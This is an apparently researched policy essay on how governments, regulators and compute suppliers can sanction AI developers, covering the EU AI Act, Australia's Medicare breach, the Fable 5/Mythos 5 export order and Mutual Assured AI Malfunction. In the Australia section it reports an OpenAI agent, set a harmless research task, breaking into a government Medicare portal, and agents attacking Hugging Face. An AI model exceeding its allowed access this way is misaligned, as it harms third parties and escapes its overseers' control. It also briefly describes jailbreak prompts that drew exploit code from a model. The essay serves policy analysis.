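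Much of the leverage the United States has not yet used is over countries other than China. Companies in Brazil, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates still receive American chips and would lose a great deal if the shipments stopped. The November rule already makes their licences depend partly on how well their governments control exports. Washington could add safety requirements in the same way, and these governments would probably give in more easily than China because they expect fewer conflicts with the United States. That would help with reckless developers in these countries, but not with those in China.

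## What regulators can impose on developers based elsewhere

A government that makes no AI chips and hosts few data centres can still set the terms on which a foreign developer sells to its residents. If the developer breaks those terms, the government can fine it or shut it out of the market. The loss *L* in the earlier model is then fines and lost sales instead of lost compute. It grows with the number of customers and how much they spend, so the European Union, with about 450 million people, can threaten a much larger loss than Australia, with about 28 million.

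### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes models given away in the course of business as well as those sold. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, which gives regulators someone to deal with.

All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An open licence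 does not exempt such a model, according to the news site Arab48.

These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists the power to restrict market access, which is the more serious threat for most large developers.

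### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

Suppose a large developer has a turnover of €40 billion and earns 20% of it in the EU, where half of its sales revenue is profit. The largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion. A year's exclusion from the EU would cost it €4 billion in profit, more than three times as much.

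Suppose the safety tests required by the Act would delay the developer's next model, and each month of delay would cost €500 million in profit worldwide. The maximum fine equals the profit lost in 2.4 months of delay. If the developer has a 50% chance of being caught and, once caught, a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected fine is €300 million, and the developer would rather risk it than accept a delay of more than about 18 days. With the same odds, the threat of a year's exclusion would make a delay of up to two months worth accepting.

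The developer could also release the model on time everywhere else and hold it back only in the EU, which would cost about €100 million a month if the EU accounts for a fifth of its profit. European customers would be safer, or at least wait longer for the model, but everyone else would get it untested.

Collecting a fine could be difficult too. Large American developers have subsidiaries, contracts and bank accounts in Europe, but a developer that only publishes its model's weights from abroad may have nothing there for the Commission to seize.

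### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers, reportedly including makers of some of the most advanced models, about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48. The second set is mainly about copyright, so only the first is evidence of the EU enforcing a safety norm.

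The legal force of these requests is not entirely clear. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". A "simple" request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises carries no duty to reply. But requests about general-purpose models rest on a different article of the Act, which requires the provider to supply the information, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't. The title therefore probably did not make these requests optional.

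In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines or market restrictions under these rules. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to impose them, because EU cases are slow. The Commission took almost two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

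Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Uuk summarises an open letter from The Future Society, other groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They urge EU leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced, and that the Commission follows its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. This second request may matter more, because a larger fine does little if the Commission learns of a breach only when the company chooses to report it.

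### American pressure on European regulators

The US government has objected to European digital rules for years, and since 2025 it has backed its objections with threats. Most of the dispute concerns competition, taxes and online speech, so it shows how well the developers' home country can coerce a regulator but provides little direct evidence about AI safety.

| American pressure | What the EU did next |
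|---|---|
| February 2025: Trump orders officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines | April 2025: fines Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its competition rules for digital markets |
| August 2025: Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considers discriminatory | September 2025: fines Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business |
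| September 2025: Trump threatens a trade investigation over the Google fine | November 2025: proposes to delay part of the AI Act. December 2025: fines X €120 million |
| December 2025: the US trade representative threatens European service companies, and the State Department bars a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country | January 2026: opens an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool |

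Despite the threats, the Commission kept fining American companies and opening cases against them, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect on the planned date.

Pressure from Washington may still have influenced the timing and size of EU penalties. The Commission reportedly held back the Google decision for several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns, and its fine on X was modest for a law that allows up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The most likely concession is the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But European companies and governments had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards were late, so it might well have happened without US pressure. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, which suggests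 that the EU wasn't simply giving in. Help Net Security says the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

On balance, American pressure seems to have made enforcement somewhat slower and more cautious without preventing it. This conclusion is tentative, because cases that officials quietly decided not to open leave no trace, and the Commission has not yet reached the point of fining a frontier developer under the AI Act.

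The threat over chips is harder for the EU to answer than a tariff, which it can match with one of its own. European companies and public bodies depend on American AI chips and cloud services, and Europe has no comparable replacement for them. The Netherlands could in principle retaliate through its control of lithography, but that power belongs to the Dutch government, and using it would also hurt the factories that supply Europe. In the model, concentrated compute raises *r*, the retaliation a regulator expects, even when the regulator's own sanction has nothing to do with compute.

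### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has a smaller market and, in 2026, had no AI safety law like the EU's. It also had an unusually clear grievance after an OpenAI agent, given the harmless task of researching medical spending, broke into a government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament:

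- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, broke in and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public.
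- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed the weakness. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

Australia therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI recorded it internally. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

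In the model's terms, *p* was close to zero unless OpenAI chose to disclose the breach, which it had no clear duty to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying a victim was at their discretion, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports.

Australia could ask questions, investigate its own systems, summon witnesses and complain in public. It got a fair amount that way. OpenAI apologised to Australians and told the inquiry that it would welcome a reporting law. Kwon travelled from the United States to testify. He admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner, and said it had learned to report incidents even before it knew all the facts.

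OpenAI paid no penalty to Australia. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened a criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

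It is also hard to credit Australia with the changes OpenAI made. The company had begun its review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it informed more than 100 organisations around the world. The week before Kwon testified, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 graphics processors and spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for other incidents. It had much bigger reasons to do this than the Australian market, including its reputation and possible action by American authorities.

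On 10 November Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. He said Australia would require companies to report breaches and would create an AI safety regulator, with "significant penalties" for companies that broke the rules. The recommendations are more tentative. The one on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider" a mandatory scheme with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations created no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

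A reporting law would help only if companies expected to lose more by concealing an incident than by reporting it. Suppose a concealed incident has a 5% chance of being discovered. The penalty for concealment would then have to be more than 20 times what the company would lose by reporting, through bad publicity, legal claims and other penalties. Whistleblower protection could raise the chance of discovery, as could better security at government agencies, which need to detect intrusions and notice emails about them. A large penalty for the incident itself could discourage reporting by giving companies more to lose from it.

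Australia could also restrict OpenAI's sales, alone or with other small markets. Acting alone would mainly punish Australian users. Albanese called the incident's direct implications minor, so a threat to ban ChatGPT over it would have been hard to believe.

### Regulators in the developers' home country

California regulates many of the same companies with much smaller fines. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

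For the hypothetical developer with a turnover of €40 billion, $1 million is less than an hour's sales. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so a court can order them to produce documents or stop a practice, and they can't avoid the order by withdrawing a product. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and many of those employees live in the state.

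Even so, the law might not have required a report on the Medicare breach, because it defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that did have to report would notify California's emergency office, which has no particular reason to tell the Australian government.

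New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law from August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy conducted by AI and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A state can enforce a rule like the Illinois one against any company with users there, because the rule forbids the service itself.

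The US federal government has put pressure on states as well as the EU over their AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. The federal government has more power over California's laws than over the EU's, because Congress could override a state law.

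China also uses access to its users to regulate foreign developers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad, but not models that companies develop without offering them to that public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

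China has little leverage over the leading American developers through market access, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there and have no sales to lose. Companies with other business in China are more exposed. Apple, which sells many phones there, chose the Chinese company Alibaba as a partner for AI features in the country. Chinese requirements also include political censorship, so compliance with them shows that market access can influence companies, but often does not show that their products are safer.

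### Do companies adopt the strictest rules everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. She argued that this happens when the market is large, the regulator is capable and strict, the customers cannot easily move away, and the company cannot divide its product or production by region.

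AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer can easily show a label or an age check to users in one region and block a feature in another. Training is much harder to divide by region. Few companies would train a frontier model twice, so if a European rule changed how they trained or tested it, customers elsewhere would get the same model. Security is also hard to divide, because a thief can steal the weights from the least protected copy.

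OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which offers a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so their signing is not clear evidence of the Brussels effect. The EU may still have done something useful by making existing practice more detailed and harder to abandon. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

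Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Brussels effect would be particularly likely for large American companies' high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed its rules for such systems to the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they were right.

The record on holding products back is clearer:

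- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information.
- Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about six months after their American launch, having blamed the EU's competition rules for the delay.
- Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied the right to use them directly to people and companies based in the EU.

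These disputes show that companies can divide their products by region when the rules seem costly or uncertain, though none of the disputes was mainly about catastrophic risk. Google and Apple came back because they wanted the customers. Meta gave its models away, so it had less to lose by excluding Europeans.

Italy got results despite being a fairly small market. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for people in Europe to object to the use of their data for training. The changes were cheap, and the regulator had listed exactly what it wanted. Italy was also applying an EU-wide law, so OpenAI had reason to fear that other EU regulators would follow.

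The same regulator acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but could do little about copies of the model because anyone could already download the weights.

Both claims about companies' behaviour are therefore partly true. A developer will probably apply a rule worldwide if it requires changes to the model itself at modest cost, and in one region if it requires changes only to the service. If the rule is expensive to follow and the market is small, the developer may leave that market instead.

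### Models that nobody sells

Information Age notes that the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It could have entered the portal even if OpenAI had no customers in Australia, and conditions on the sale of ChatGPT there would not have applied to it.

The AI Act has a similar limit. It covers models on the EU market and generally leaves out research and testing before release. Once a provider releases a model, its duties also cover the model's development, so the Commission can ask how the company trained and protected it. A company that expects to sell a model in Europe therefore has a reason to be careful while developing it. But a company that keeps its most dangerous model for its own researchers, or releases it only outside Europe, has no European sales of that model to lose.

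A government could close part of this gap by making the sale of one model conditional on how the company handles all its others. OpenAI or Google would then have more to lose, but enforcing the condition would cut customers off from products that may be safe. It would not affect a military laboratory or a developer that sells nothing abroad. The regulator would also have to find out what was happening inside a foreign data centre.

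British lawmakers identified the same problem in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop.

Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would make a company criminally liable if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. If parliament based liability on where the harm occurred, the offence could cover a company's internal agent that attacked an Australian website, even if the company sold nothing in Australia. But the offence would apply only after the harm was done, and Australia would still have to find the evidence and collect the fine from a company whose staff and servers are mostly in the United States.

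The Australian government is encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give it more "access and influence" with them, according to Information Age. A court could have a training site in Australia inspected or shut down. But Australia would first have to attract the data centres, and companies could choose a country with less oversight.

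## Chip makers, cloud providers and AI companies as enforcers

Australia has no access to the data centres where OpenAI's agents run, but the companies that own them do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a supplier could stop a training run that no Australian court could reach. Suppliers can refuse a customer without a treaty or a new law, but they need a reason to turn away a paying customer, and so far they have seldom done so over safety.

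### What each kind of firm can withhold

A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips and stop updating the software that runs them. The chips already installed keep working, as they do under export controls, so the penalty grows only as competitors install newer ones.

A cloud provider can act much faster. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, saying that Parler had failed to remove calls for violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which may slow a cut-off. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Elon Musk said that SpaceX's first lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic was for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. A developer could finish a training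 run in that time.

A model developer can close an account just as quickly. This hurts companies that build products on the model, but does little to another frontier developer, which has its own. The main exception is distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. A laboratory that depends on distillation would lose a source of training data if the other developer could recognise its accounts and closed them.

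### Cloud providers as intermediate regulators

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI developers through their cloud providers, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. A provider would have four jobs:

- It would secure the models and hardware in its data centres.
- It would keep records of large workloads.
- It would verify who its customers are and what they are doing.
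- It would enforce rules by limiting or ending access.

Much of this builds on what providers already do. A provider can estimate the size of a training run from billing records, without reading the customer's data or code. A legal duty to act would also raise *q*, the target's estimate of the chance that a breach leads to a sanction, because the provider could no longer ignore a breach to keep a good customer.

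Governments have so far adopted some of the checks but not the safety rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that were training large models useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order a year later. The November 2026 remote-access rule requires checks on data-centre customers, but these cover ownership, not safety testing.

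### Why companies have cut customers off

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its models if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by groups based in China or other countries it does not serve. It argued that those countries' governments could force the companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to advance rival ones. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer will therefore sometimes give up revenue to uphold a policy. But this policy was closer to an embargo than to a sanction for unsafe conduct, because a Chinese-owned company could regain access only by changing its owners, however safely it behaved.

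OpenAI's plan to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, looks commercial. OpenAI announced the plan on 28 August 2026 and proposed 12 November as the end date. It was responding to Cursor's purchase by SpaceX, which owns one of OpenAI's competitors, and not to anything unsafe that Cursor had done.

Microsoft came closer to enforcing a norm in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The newspaper also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. The norm did not concern safe AI development, but the case shows that a provider may depend on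 journalists to learn what a customer is doing, and that the customer may move its data before the provider acts.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted through a model developer. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, only for trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

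Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the flaw with White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials too, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports. Events on 12 June moved quickly:

- In the morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
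- At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down.
- At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order to stop all access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees.
- By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government had withdrawn a model worldwide in less than five hours, faster than any restriction on chip sales could work.

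The order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

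Both grounds looked weak. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Answering a prompt also probably doesn't count as exporting a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive an answer but never see the model's weights or source code. The order also conflicts with the earlier advice on cloud services that casts doubt on the remote-access rule. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct its source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

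On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

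By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) and compute for joint research. Some of this continued work that was nearly two years old, so not all of it resulted from the order.

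### Was this enforcement of a safety norm?

The June order is the closest a state has come to punishing a frontier developer for inadequate safeguards, and the developer changed its product within three weeks. But there was no published standard for how well a model had to resist jailbreaks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

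Anthropic also tested eight other models, some much less capable, and found that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, officials could have made the same accusation against almost any developer. In the model, *p* and *f* would then be nearly equal, and the threat would give nobody a reason to be more careful.

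The government argued that a way around Mythos's safeguards matters more because Mythos is more capable than other models. A source familiar with official thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. The government's argument was about safety, and the controls did end after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

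Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". S&P Global reports that Under Secretary Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told lawmakers the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". A developer that suspects a political motive will raise its estimate of *g*, the chance of being punished whatever it does.

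The order still seems to have influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. The government can make American developers more cautious even without a clear rule, though they may focus more on pleasing officials than on safety.

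### What it cost America's allies

Users in allied countries lost access though they had broken no rule. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said the order had suddenly cut off hospitals, companies and researchers (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. When Fable returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for its international partners.

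European politicians responded by calling for "sovereign AI", models and data centres under their own countries' control. In early June, the European Commission had already proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission's plans require about €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud services, AI and software over a decade, and it has not said exactly how it would finance this. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from abroad, so independence is a long way off.

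Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage its allies to depend on it less. In the earlier model, any country without assurance reacts the same way. If allies became independent, the United States would have less to withhold from a reckless developer on their territory.

### Would firms discipline one another?

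Amazon's role in the June events shows how mixed a company's motives can be. Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute, sells access to Anthropic's models, competes with it and owns a large stake in it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has invested around $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and that an April filing valued its stake at about $74 billion.

Amazon reported the flaw anyway, which suggests that a large investment doesn't always keep a company quiet. But Amazon may also have wanted to slow a competitor or protect its own cloud customers. It left the government to decide whether to cut Anthropic off.

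A company loses much less by reporting a flaw than by ending a large contract. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. That is about $11 billion a year. In the model, Amazon is the sender and this business raises *k*, the sender's own cost, so Amazon's threat to end the contract over a moderate safety breach would be hard to believe.

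Anthropic could lose customers as well as compute. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The company warned investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute.

SpaceX has made the most explicit private threat. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back its compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) notes that the formal press release did not include this condition. The software developer Simon Willison presumes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

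Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it could recover some of that money by using the chips for its own models, so its threat is more believable than Amazon's. But being able to use the chips itself also gives SpaceX a commercial reason to make a false accusation. Musk has also said that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight, a reason unrelated to safety.

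Developers can protect themselves by using several compute suppliers, and Anthropic added Microsoft as a supplier in November 2025. If one supplier dropped Anthropic, the others could replace some of the lost compute, though probably not quickly while chips are scarce. Anthropic's customers can switch models more easily than Anthropic can switch suppliers. During the June suspension they could still use Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check their contracts and data rules before moving work to another model.

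A cloud company has no such power over developers with their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were using only about half of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and Musk's AI company were using the rest, mostly on chips they or their parent companies owned. Google is especially hard for other companies to pressure because it also designs its own chips.

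### The limits of competition law

Several cloud providers acting together could impose a heavier penalty than one acting alone, but they would also face more legal risk. American and European law give most companies wide freedom to choose their customers, though dominant firms have less. Both are much stricter when competitors agree to refuse a customer.

Two American cases show why a safety justification may not protect companies from competition law. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that an industry association had unfairly refused to certify its gas burner as safe, and that gas companies then would not supply anyone who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would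 lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because competition law does not let an industry decide that competition is harmful.

An agreement by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to deny compute to a developer they considered unsafe could run into the first problem. A pact among developers to train new models more slowly could run into the second. Neither agreement would necessarily be illegal, since courts look closely at the details, but the uncertainty would discourage companies from making one.

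Shared technical standards are legally safer. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use in an attack and how easy they are to find. The scale could reduce false accusations by letting companies and officials judge severity the same way. The proposal covers how a developer should respond to a jailbreak, but the published outline has no penalty for a developer that does nothing.

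Companies can also report their concerns to the government, as Amazon did. American law generally protects such reports even when they harm a competitor, unless they are a sham. Governments can then impose penalties that competitors could not safely agree on among themselves. The protection also covers companies with selfish motives, so officials would need staff who can check the companies' claims. A legislature could go further and exempt specified safety agreements from competition law, ideally with a public body to approve each refusal of service.

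### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

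None of these commitments, as reported, included a penalty for a company that broke its commitment. Evaluators could raise *p* by discovering a breach, but the other developers have not said how they would respond. The commentator thezvi, who read Anthropic's prospectus, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will not slow down alone either. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, *B*, the gain from breaking a pact on the pace of development, is very large, and only a severe penalty could keep companies from breaking it.

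Employees have spoken out as well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans, and recently departed employees of AI companies appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks in October. A resignation deprives a company of some talent and may damage its reputation, but it hurts only the employee's own company, which may be more careful than its competitors. To deter defection, employees at several companies would have to agree in advance to leave whichever one broke a stated rule, and the 2026 protests did not include such a pledge.

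### Who can sanction the hyperscalers?

AI developers have little power over their cloud providers. Anthropic could remove its models from Amazon's and Google's platforms, but those companies together earned about $351 million from it in distribution fees in 2025, a trivial sum for either. It could also spend less on compute, but chips are scarce, so the providers could probably find other customers. Nvidia could refuse to supply a hyperscaler, but it would lose one of its largest buyers and push the hyperscaler towards designing more of its own chips.

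The US government has the most power over these companies. It can send them the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, sue them under competition law, or refuse licences for the chips they want to install abroad. But it depends on them for much of its computing, which gives it a reason to avoid a long dispute.

Governments outside the United States can fine the hyperscalers or seize data centres on their territory, but they could hardly exclude the companies without shutting down services that their own hospitals and ministries use. If a hyperscaler trained a dangerous model in the United States and the US government did not object, foreign governments would have few peaceful ways to stop it.

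## Threats of sabotage and military force

A government that can't stop a foreign developer by restricting its chips, fining it or reducing its sales could threaten to damage its data centres. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged its structure, according to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*. The UAE's stock market closed for two days because of technical outages. The strikes show that a state can disable foreign data centres, but they don't show that it could use this power to uphold a safety norm, because they were acts of war rather than a response to unsafe AI development.

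### The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would come to threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

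The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance. The threatened response could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on other assets.

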